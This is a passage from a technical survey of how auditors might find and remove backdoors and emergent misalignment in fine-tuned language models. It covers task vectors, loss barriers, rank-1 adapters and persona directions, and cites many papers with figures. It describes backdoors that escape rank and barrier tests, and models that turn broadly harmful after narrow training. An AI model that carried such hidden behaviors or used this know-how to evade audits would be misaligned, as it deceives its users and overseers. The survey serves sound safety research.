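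Shrinking the whole update is an alternative, but it helps only if the harm fades before the useful skill does. That happened with the scrambled solutions, where too strong an update caused much of the harm. The approximation above doesn't imply that the same would happen with a backdoor, which might survive at a strength where the ordinary skill has already gone. To find out, the auditor would have to measure the harmful behavior at each strength, which requires already having a way to trigger it.

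A backdoor can also lie in directions that account for little of the update. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied six kinds of backdoor in models that describe images. The singular values of the backdoored updates were nearly identical to those of a clean update, so no rank measure could distinguish them. The backdoored updates differed in a few of their leading directions, which were more than 70 degrees away from the clean update's, while most were within 30 degrees.

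Removing those few directions, which held 3–15% of the update's energy, cut the backdoor's success rate to 0% in all six cases. Yang and colleagues then removed the same number of directions that the two updates shared most closely. This removed more of the update's energy and damaged the image captions. Yet four of the six backdoors still worked, one of them 93% of the time. Removing random leading directions gave erratic results.

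The unusual directions were necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only those directions from the update, the backdoor rarely worked, so it also relied on directions that served the ordinary task. Finding the unusual directions required a clean reference for comparison, but eight training steps on 64 clean examples were enough to produce one. The method also selects directions to delete in models that have no backdoor, so an auditor can't treat a selection as evidence of tampering. In one such model, deleting the selected directions lowered accuracy on questions about images from 71.0% to 66.9%.

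Even a correctly identified direction may also affect other behaviors. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that a single activation direction largely captured a language model's backdoor but overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Deleting only the backdoor direction made the model more harmful. They avoided most of this side effect by editing the weights so that four refusal directions stayed intact. Their method requires knowing the trigger, because they estimated the backdoor direction from prompts that contained it.

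## Task vectors and straight-line paths between models

Researchers can treat a fine-tuning update as a single vector from the original model's weights to the fine-tuned model's weights, then scale it, reverse it or combine it with other such vectors. These edits often work, which can make a fine-tuned behavior look like one simple direction in weight space.

### Adding and subtracting a fine-tune

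Let θ₀ be a list of all the original model's weights and θ_fine-tuned the same list after fine-tuning. The task vector is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀

It allows three basic edits:

- θ₀ + ατ applies the fine-tune at strength α, where α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model.
- θ₀ − ατ moves the original model in the opposite direction.
- θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ combines two fine-tunes of the same original.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They compared this with several alternatives:

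| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction did little damage as measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size. Each percentage is based on 1,000 outputs, so subtraction reduced the number of toxic outputs from 48 to 8.

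An auditor can't remove a hidden behavior from a suspect model this easily. The model's task vector contains everything fine-tuning added, so subtracting all of it returns the original model. Ilharco and colleagues could make a separate task vector for toxicity because they knew which behavior to remove and had examples of it.

Adding task vectors also worked well in image classifiers. When the researchers added the vectors for two tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned on those tasks separately. The best combination of all eight task vectors kept 91.2%.

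### One direction with any rank

A task vector τ is one direction by construction, because the difference between any two lists of numbers is a single vector. Reshaping τ into the model's matrices gives an update ΔW for each matrix, and these updates can have full rank. Searching along a finished update requires only one number, α, even when the update itself is complex.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly at right angles, except for similar tasks such as reading digits in two datasets. They suggested that this helps the vectors combine. But adding τ₂ can harm the first task even if τ₂ is at right angles to τ₁. As with compression errors, the damage depends on how sharply the first task's loss curves in the direction of the change.

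### Interference between task vectors

Researchers call such damage interference, and much recent work tries to predict or reduce it. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the disturbance before the models are combined. Under its noise model, the disturbance is proportional to the strength α and to the square root of an interference measure, so doubling α increases the disturbance as much as quadrupling the interference measure.

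*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply adding task vectors was the only one of three weight-space methods to give consistent gains when combining varied fine-tunes. The two more elaborate methods gave no significant gains.

The singular directions of each matrix's update help explain why merged tasks interfere with each other. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that a small fraction of these directions is enough to preserve what each layer does for its task. This is compatible with the long tail of weaker directions that Altaf measured, since a direction can have nonzero strength without mattering much for the task. *AdaRank* (2025) added singular directions from one task to a model that already contained the other tasks' full vectors. The strongest directions usually helped their own task most but also interfered most with the others.

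If the strong directions affect many tasks, subtracting a task vector can also remove abilities unrelated to its task. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the toxicity experiment with Llama-2 7B, and this time plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with other task vectors. The researchers compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tunes, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and subtracted only the part unique to the toxic vector. This reduced toxicity while preserving the other abilities.

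Perplexity on Wikipedia text would miss some losses of reasoning ability, so the earlier success with GPT-2 may have depended partly on a lenient test. But the models also differ in size and training, so the cause is not clear from this comparison.

### Steering sycophancy and other traits

Task vectors can also change a model's character. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress evil, hallucination, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They prompted the models to show each trait, and a judge model scored how strongly the answers showed it.

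They compared ordinary task vectors with rank-1 edits that need no fine-tuning. To make such an edit, they first found an activation direction for the trait by comparing the model's average activations on answers with and without it. They then built a rank-1 change to selected attention matrices that pushes the output along this direction, and subtracted it. The results for Llama were:

| Edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math (GSM8K) |
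|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Only the trait's own task vector subtracted | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 67.0–67.6% | 75.6–76.7% |
| All three task vectors subtracted | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6% | 32.9% |
| All three rank-1 edits subtracted | 0.03 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4% | 79.2% |

Subtracting any one task vector did little damage, but subtracting all three cut math accuracy by more than half and made hallucination harder to suppress. Perin and colleagues summed the edits at their original strengths, so a smaller combined edit might have done less harm. *Personality Vector* (2025) also found weaker effects when combining five personality traits and linked this to similarities among the traits' task vectors.

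The edits show that a rank-1 weight change is enough to suppress these traits, but fine-tuning a model to have them might still produce a higher-rank update.

The edits also change behaviors other than the ones they are named for. In Qwen, the edit against hallucination alone lowered the evil score from 69.9 to 0.02 and the sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. Another method, contrastive weight steering, which uses the weight difference between models fine-tuned toward opposite behaviors, suppressed hallucination in Llama but reduced math accuracy from 77.1% to 0.3%.

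Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to the strongest singular directions of one MLP matrix. Weakening the strongest direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying it increased sycophancy. These directions are a small target, but they come from the model's full weights, not from a fine-tuning update. Perin and colleagues could also control sycophancy through attention matrices, so an edit that works in one place does not show that training introduced the behavior there.

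### Barriers on the line between two models

Task arithmetic assumes that points between and beyond trained models are also working models. This is not obvious, because a network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way. To test it for two models A and B, researchers evaluate models on the straight line

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ from 0 to 1

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the usual definition of the loss barrier, which they credit to Frankle and colleagues (2020):

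barrier = max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Two models have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero.

Suppose a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (*ab* − 1)², so the models (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all have zero loss.

- From (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the worst point is (1.5, 0.75). There *ab* is 1.125, so the barrier is about 0.016.
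- From (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the line passes through (0, 0), where the network always returns zero. The barrier is 1.

The second pair has a large barrier even though both models compute the same function. The barrier comes from a symmetry in which reversing the sign of both weights leaves their product unchanged. Larger networks have similar symmetries. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. Researchers therefore often align separately trained models before measuring the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does this for independently trained language models, using a wider set of symmetries than reordering alone.

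The definition works best when both models have similar losses. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at A to 0.6 at B, the formula gives a barrier of 0.2 even though the loss never exceeds B's. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) instead measures only how far the loss rises above that of the worse model, which gives a barrier of zero in this example. The choice of definition matters when comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, because their losses on the fine-tuning task usually differ considerably.

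### Fine-tunes that land in separate regions

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that researchers commonly see straight low-loss paths between models that share an early part of their training or whose symmetries have been aligned. Frankle and colleagues demonstrated such paths for models with shared early training in 2020. That same year, Neyshabur and colleagues found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained model were linearly connected, while models trained from scratch had loss barriers between them even if they began with the same random weights.

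Fine-tuning from a common model does not always have this effect. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT models fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. They performed similarly on ordinary test examples but differently on sentence pairs with the same words and different meanings. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies mainly on shared words may predict that it does.

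The researchers compared the five models that handled such pairs best with the five that handled them worst. Lines between models in the same group had small barriers or none, but the loss on ordinary examples rose substantially along lines between the groups. In a larger analysis, they clustered the models by the highest barrier on any part of the line between any two models. A model's cluster predicted how it would handle the difficult pairs, and a similar pattern appeared in paraphrase detection. Models deep inside one cluster tended to stay there as training continued.

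This is encouraging for an auditor because a measurement on ordinary data predicted behavior on unusual inputs. But the two clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data, and Juneja and colleagues report that plain distance between the weights gave results similar to those of their barrier measure. The behaviors were also broad strategies that affected many inputs, not responses to a rare trigger.

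### Different mechanisms, with or without a barrier

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) proposed a general explanation for barriers that remain between two models even after alignment. They conjectured that such models must rely on different mechanisms, as when one image classifier relies on an object's shape and another on its background. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected.

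They tested this by adding small boxes to images, whose position indicated the correct label. A model trained on these images learned to use the box, and they then fine-tuned it on images without boxes. Models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates were usually still linearly connected to their starting point and still used the box. Large learning rates created barriers and made the models ignore the box.

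Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,500 clean images, then replaced the object in each test image but left the box in place. A model fine-tuned at a small learning rate still gave the answer indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. They then trained a model with a penalty that created a barrier and a term that trained it to treat images with and without boxes alike. This model followed the box only 8.75% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.1%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

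A model can learn a new dataset well while keeping an old shortcut, and the loss may stay flat along the straight line between its starting weights and its final ones. The conjecture by Lubana and colleagues also works in only one direction. They allow that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected, so an auditor cannot take the absence of a loss barrier as evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing important.

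### What large language models add

Fine-tuned language models share nearly all of their training history, so *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes straight, low-loss paths as more plausible between them than between independently trained models. It adds that this doesn't guarantee that arbitrary fine-tunes will combine safely.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how the performance of models with about 7 or 8 billion weights changes as those weights move in a straight line away from their original values. In most random directions, scores for general knowledge, math, coding and safety stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5 7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions caused no loss of safety at a certain small distance. These flat regions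 appear only when answers are scored as right or wrong, while the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers change smoothly throughout.

They then moved the model along the directions of three actual fine-tunes, rescaled to the same length as the random ones. The model behaved much as it had in random directions when moved toward a version of Qwen trained on similar data. The safe range was narrower in the direction of a fine-tune on a common instruction dataset. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction set by ten training steps on harmful examples, while general knowledge, math and coding stayed intact.

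One behavior can therefore stay nearly constant along a line while another changes sharply. An auditor who checked only math and coding along the third line would have found nothing unusual.

### Does a flat line mean few dimensions?

The absence of a barrier on the straight line between two models does not imply that the difference between them is simple. Any two models lie on a line, and that line has one dimension whether or not there is a barrier. A random change to a large weight matrix almost certainly has full rank, yet most of the random changes that Chen and colleagues tested did no measurable harm. Nor does a large barrier imply a complex difference, since the models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a large barrier between them but differ in only two weights.

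If loss stays flat along the straight lines between many models, that may even suggest that their differences are high-dimensional. Even with no loss barriers between them, 500 fine-tunes can differ from each other in 499 independent directions. A wide region of good models leaves more room for such differences. Similarly, the abundance of solutions explained why a small random search could succeed.

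A flat line is also a weak sign that two models have something in common, because moving toward a random point may be just as harmless. Kiss and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. Moving each model 10% of the way toward an aligned, separately trained model raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it 10% of the way toward a random point equally far away had no effect on average, so the gain, though tiny, was specific to trained models, while flatness was not.

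### Misaligned models and the line between them

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) applied these ideas to emergent misalignment by comparing models fine-tuned on different narrowly harmful datasets. Their weight updates had relatively high cosine similarity. The updates also shared lower-dimensional subspaces, as measured by the angles between the subspaces and how much of one lay within another. Models on the straight line between two misaligned models remained coherent and broadly misaligned.

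A second version of the paper also reports cross-task linearity. This means that the activations of a model on the line are close to the same weighted average of the activations at its two ends:

h(λ) ≈ (1 − λ)h_A + λh_B

This property is stronger than a low barrier because it concerns what happens inside the model. Suppose two misaligned models have strengths of 4 and 6 along a shared harmful direction. If the property holds, the model halfway between them has a strength of about 5, so it should also be misaligned. Evidence from activations, including results in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, also suggests that such a shared direction exists.

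However, harmful behavior could persist along the line even if the updates had nothing in common. The halfway model is

θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂

so it contains both fine-tunes at half strength. If half of τ₁ is enough to make the original model misaligned, the halfway model may be misaligned regardless of where τ₂ points. The right control is therefore θ₀ + ½τ₁ alone, or a line from a misaligned model to a harmless fine-tune. If misalignment disappears there but persists between two misaligned models, the shared directions probably matter.

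The similarity of the updates also needs a control, because Altaf found that even harmless fine-tunes of one model overlap well above chance. To show that a direction is specific to harm, researchers would have to find that misaligned updates resemble each other more than they resemble harmless updates of similar size made with the same training recipe.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a test of task arithmetic on Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers trained one adapter on each of four kinds of bad data, added the adapters together, and measured how much the result raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The combined adapter raised it by 115.6, but three of the four adapters raised it more on their own, so the effects did not simply add up. Training one adapter on all four kinds of data raised it by 128.2. An equally varied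 mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2, so most of the rise was not specific to harmful training.

The researchers also tried to remove misalignment by subtracting the part of each update associated with a harmful persona. That part made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment in any of three models. They note that they may have subtracted the wrong part. Another set of weight directions, built from the updates themselves, held a much larger share of the change than chance would predict, but they did not test removing that share after training. Similarity between updates therefore does not guarantee that an auditor can remove misalignment by subtraction.

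### A subspace shared by hundreds of models

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* makes the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture tend to use the same few weight directions, largely regardless of task, data or random starting point. The study covered more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, about 500 image transformers and 50 versions of Llama 3 8B.

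For each layer, the researchers stacked the corresponding matrices from all the models, subtracted an average, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt each model from only the strongest directions. In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation in every layer. Adapters rebuilt from the strongest directions still worked well, including on tasks not used to find the directions, while those rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

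The image transformers gave a similar result. Rebuilding models from a 16-dimensional subspace lowered average accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1% for models in the original collection and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models outside it.

Each model takes more than 16 numbers to describe, even when the shared subspace is "sixteen-dimensional." If the method finds 16 shared directions for one side of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each model needs 16 × 4,096, or 65,536, numbers of its own for that matrix. If it finds 16 shared directions for each side, each model needs 16 × 16, or 256.

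The claim needs several controls before it can count as evidence about fine-tuning:

- **The shared starting model.** Fine-tunes of one model have similar weights even if their updates have nothing in common. Subtracting the original weights first would isolate the updates. Adapters already do this, but the analyses of full weights do not always.
- **The average model.** The method adds the average back when it rebuilds a model. The average alone might already score well, so researchers should report its accuracy separately.
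- **The training recipe.** If adapters start from the same random matrix A, they share directions before learning anything. A collection with different seeds and settings would test this.
- **A fairer comparison subspace.** The strongest directions should beat the leftovers in almost any collection. A harder test would use an equally large subspace taken from the original weights or from models trained on meaningless text.

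Some of the evidence avoids the first problem. For nine image networks trained from scratch on different datasets, rebuilding the models reduced average accuracy on a set of unseen tasks only from 81.0% to 77.9%. The paper's theory cannot resolve the remaining problems. It gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace from enough models, but the researchers state that it does not prove that one exists in real networks. They also leave experiments that isolate the individual causes to future work.

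Even if a universal subspace exists, it might be of little use for finding harmful behavior, because its directions would be typical of fine-tuning in general. The unusual part of a particular model could be lost by projecting onto the subspace, and such losses can affect accuracy. When the researchers trained an image transformer using only 10,000 coefficients in the shared subspace, its accuracy on a flower dataset was 90.1%, compared with 98.8% for full training, so it made about eight times as many errors.

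### Could a barrier reveal a hidden behavior?

An auditor with the original and fine-tuned models could easily measure the loss along the line between them. A barrier would be a reason to look more closely, but it would not show that the fine-tuned model has hidden behavior. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between BERT models trained with different random seeds, and Lubana and colleagues created barriers by raising the learning rate. In the latter work, the models with barriers were the ones that had stopped using the unwanted shortcut.

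A flat line would be even less informative, because the barrier is based on the average loss over the auditor's test inputs. Behavior that depends on a rare trigger barely changes that average, just as it barely changes an average accuracy score.

Measuring along the line with triggered inputs would solve this problem. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) did this between backdoored models and versions that defenders had tried to clean. It tracked how often the backdoor failed, found large barriers, and concluded that the two kinds of model lie in separate regions. Some rise in the failure rate is unavoidable, since the backdoor works at one end of the line and mostly fails at the other. The test also requires the trigger, and an auditor who has the trigger can try it directly on the suspect model.

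Comparing several fine-tunes may be more promising. If a developer trained many models with the same recipe and one had barriers to all the others, the auditor would know which to examine first. The comparison could reveal a broad difference in strategy like the one in BERT. It would probably miss a narrow backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior almost unchanged, and it would not help if every model had the same hidden behavior.

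## Harmful behavior that follows a few activation directions

Researchers also look for harmful behavior in a model's activations, because comparing two models' weights doesn't show what either one computes on a given prompt. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which appears on ordinary questions, so researchers can study it without knowing a secret trigger.

### A detector and an output vector

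In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row and B a single column. If *x* is the vector entering the adapted matrix, the adapter adds this to the matrix's output:

B(A·*x*)

A·*x* is a single number that measures how strongly *x* points along A. The adapter therefore uses A as a detector to set how much of a fixed vector, B, to add. If A·*x* is 2 for one token and 0 for another, the adapter adds 2B to the output for the first token and nothing for the second.

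If a rank-1 adapter sits on the last matrix of an MLP, its output goes straight into the residual stream, so B is an activation direction. How broadly the adapter changes behavior depends on A. The adapter adds B everywhere if A responds about equally to every prompt, but it changes only medical answers if A responds only to medical questions.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers can also find a direction in a model that has no rank-1 adapter. They collect answers that show a behavior and answers that don't, run both through the model, and subtract the average activations at one layer:

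*d* = (mean activation on misaligned answers) − (mean activation on aligned answers)

They test the direction in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of *d* to the residual stream. Ablation removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along *d*, leaving *h* − (*h*·*d̂*)*d̂*, where *d̂* is *d* scaled to length 1. For example, ablating the direction (1, 0) turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4).

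If steering with a direction makes an ordinary model misaligned, that direction is enough to produce the behavior. If ablating a direction stops a misaligned model from misbehaving, the misbehavior depended on that direction. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Both tests need a random direction of the same size as a control, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model.

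In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for activation directions. Their method needs only a description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For the trait "evil", the original model answers the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. A judge model keeps the questions on which the model followed both instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations under each. Chen, Arditi and colleagues argue that narrow harmful training shifts a model along such vectors.

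### One adapter on one matrix

The first open models with emergent misalignment were hard to study. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33%. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned models on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

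These rates come from eight open-ended questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The researchers then reduced the update to a single rank-1 adapter on the last MLP matrix in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. Full fine-tuning of the same model produced rates of up to 36%, so the adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment but not to reach the highest rates.

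In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a difference-in-means direction from a rank-1 fine-tune. Steering the original model with this direction produced misalignment, and ablating it reduced misalignment in other fine-tunes, including ones trained on different data. Directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that all these models were fine-tunes of one assistant model.

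### Doubts about the evaluation questions

Some readers doubted that such misalignment should be called broad. The training data consists of requests for advice in plain English, as do several of the eight questions, such as one about making money quickly. Going from bad medical advice to bad financial advice is a smaller step than going from insecure code to conversation, and the code data had a much weaker effect. The researchers replied that a model trained on mildly wrong medical advice may tell users to start a pyramid scheme, which they consider a large step. They had also found that 90% of the sports-trained model's misaligned answers were not about sport.

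Li and colleagues, who argue that emergent misalignment "is not magical", tested the effect of format by rewriting the same content as either advice or code. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

They also evaluated models on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activation was from the average activation on the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so distance would predict single answers less well. Still, the effect appears to fade with distance from the training data, and a headline rate appears to depend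 heavily on the choice of questions.

### An abrupt turn during training

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the rank-1 adapter's vector made a sudden, sharp turn during training, which the researchers linked to the start of misalignment. They measured the turn by comparing the vector's displacement from a given step to an earlier one with its displacement from that same step to a later one. The cosine between the two displacements is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angle turn, and 1 if it reverses.

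Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5 14B and financial advice, alternating between harmful and safe training data. They saw a sharp turn near step 200 of the first harmful phase, but later phases instead showed many peaks and troughs that did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because they seem to have compared the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a separate rank-32 run.

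The researchers also found that much of the apparent cure from 40 safe examples came from a superficial difference in length between the safe answers and the much shorter harmful ones. At first, further harmful training could not make the model misaligned again, but it did after they matched the lengths.

### Ten features in GPT-4o

An average difference between activations can mix many changes. Wang and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

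The researchers ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 high-ranking features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was the "toxic persona" direction described earlier. Steering against the others also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

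The toxic persona feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and several other features respond to sarcasm or satire. The features also cause different kinds of harm. Steering with the sarcasm and satire feature led to more factual errors, while steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. Each harmful dataset activated a different mix of features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behavior matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

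Misalignment in GPT-4o therefore involves several directions, even though one of them is especially useful for controlling it. The number ten also depends partly on the selection procedure, since a different cutoff would have kept more or fewer features.

Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning strengthens these existing features because the features make the harmful training answers more likely. Their reinforcement learning experiments fit this explanation, since rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer.

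Li and colleagues dispute that the model switches entirely to an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, evilness showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. This is good evidence against a complete switch but weaker evidence against persona features, since fine-tuning could strengthen a feature more on some prompts than on others.

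### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained only on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that this narrow solution exists, but that general misalignment is more stable and more efficient, in that it fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights.

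A toy version of the rank-1 detector shows how this can happen. Suppose every medical question gives the input (3, 1) and every other question gives (3, 0). The first number reflects what all questions have in common, and the second indicates whether the question is medical. Training must make A·*x* equal to 1 on medical questions.

| Detector A | Length | Response to medical questions | Response to other questions |
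|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When gradient descent starts from zero and uses only medical questions, it moves A along (3, 1), so it ends at the first detector. Nothing in the training data favors the narrow detector, which has to be about three times as long because it can't use the strongest part of the input.

An added penalty can change the outcome. The training loss becomes

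ordinary loss + λ·D_KL

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With such a penalty, Soligo and colleagues could train a narrowly misaligned model. But the narrow solution is fragile. Even a little further training without the penalty brings general misalignment back, according to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

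Kaczér and colleagues compared this penalty with preventive steering, a method proposed in *Persona Vectors*. It adds the evil vector to the activations during training and stops adding it afterward. Since the vector already pushes the model toward harmful answers, the weights have less reason to move that way. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions: no defense / penalty / preventive steering | Misaligned answers in the training domain: no defense / penalty / preventive steering |
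|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 0.4% / 0.1% | 51.6% / 25.7% / 51.3% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 1.6% / 0.2% | 51.7% / 35.8% / 29.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 2.2% / 1.0% | 22.7% / 8.7% / 3.9% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 2.0% / 1.8% | 16.8% / 6.6% / 6.2% |

Both defenses nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but they usually weakened the narrow behavior too. This is unsurprising for the penalty, which Kaczér and colleagues applied to the harmful training examples themselves. Preventive steering barely affected insecure code but greatly reduced bad legal advice, perhaps because giving bad advice depends more on the general evil direction than writing insecure code does. But each figure comes from a single training run.

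Steering a model away from its misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5 32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B version. Steering along random directions caused no increase. One explanation is that the weights compensated for the steering to fit the harmful data, and the compensation remained after the steering stopped.

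Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to be enough to reach a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, and always with LoRA.

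### Adapter rank and broad misalignment

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study by the research organization FAR.AI, proposed that LoRA itself encourages the general solution. If an adapter has too little capacity to learn a new skill properly, strengthening a persona that the model already has may be the best it can do. A very small adapter would learn too little to cause harm, and a very large one could learn the narrow task, so misalignment should peak at a middle rank. Other studies have since varied the rank too:

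| Study | Model and training data | Ranks | Misalignment as rank increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, insecure code | 2–512 | Peaks near rank 50, then falls |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 32B, insecure code | 1–64 | Falls from 10.4% to 1.3% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, insecure code | 1–64 | Stays at about 2% or less |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma 3 4B, racist remarks about photos of faces | 8–256 | Score rises from 39 to 71 out of 100 |

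The last row comes from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), which studied a model that takes both images and text.

Cundy's result fits the hypothesis but is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two evaluation questions. Models that learned the task better also answered more often in code, which the judge tends to mark as incoherent. Some misalignment remained even at high ranks, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

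Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer decline, which remained when they counted only coherent answers in prose. They attribute the decline to both rank and how far training had gone, because their rank-64 adapters always reached a lower training loss than their rank-1 adapters.

The opposite trend in Gulati and Raval's study may have occurred because they increased LoRA's scaling constant in proportion to the rank, so adding rank-1 pieces could make the whole update stronger. Their higher-rank adapters may simply have learned the racist remarks better. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a low or high rank makes an adapter safe.

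### Directions that only partly overlap

If every harmful fine-tune used the same direction, an auditor could find it once and check for it everywhere. Li and colleagues compared the misalignment directions of fine-tunes of the same original model:

| Training data | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
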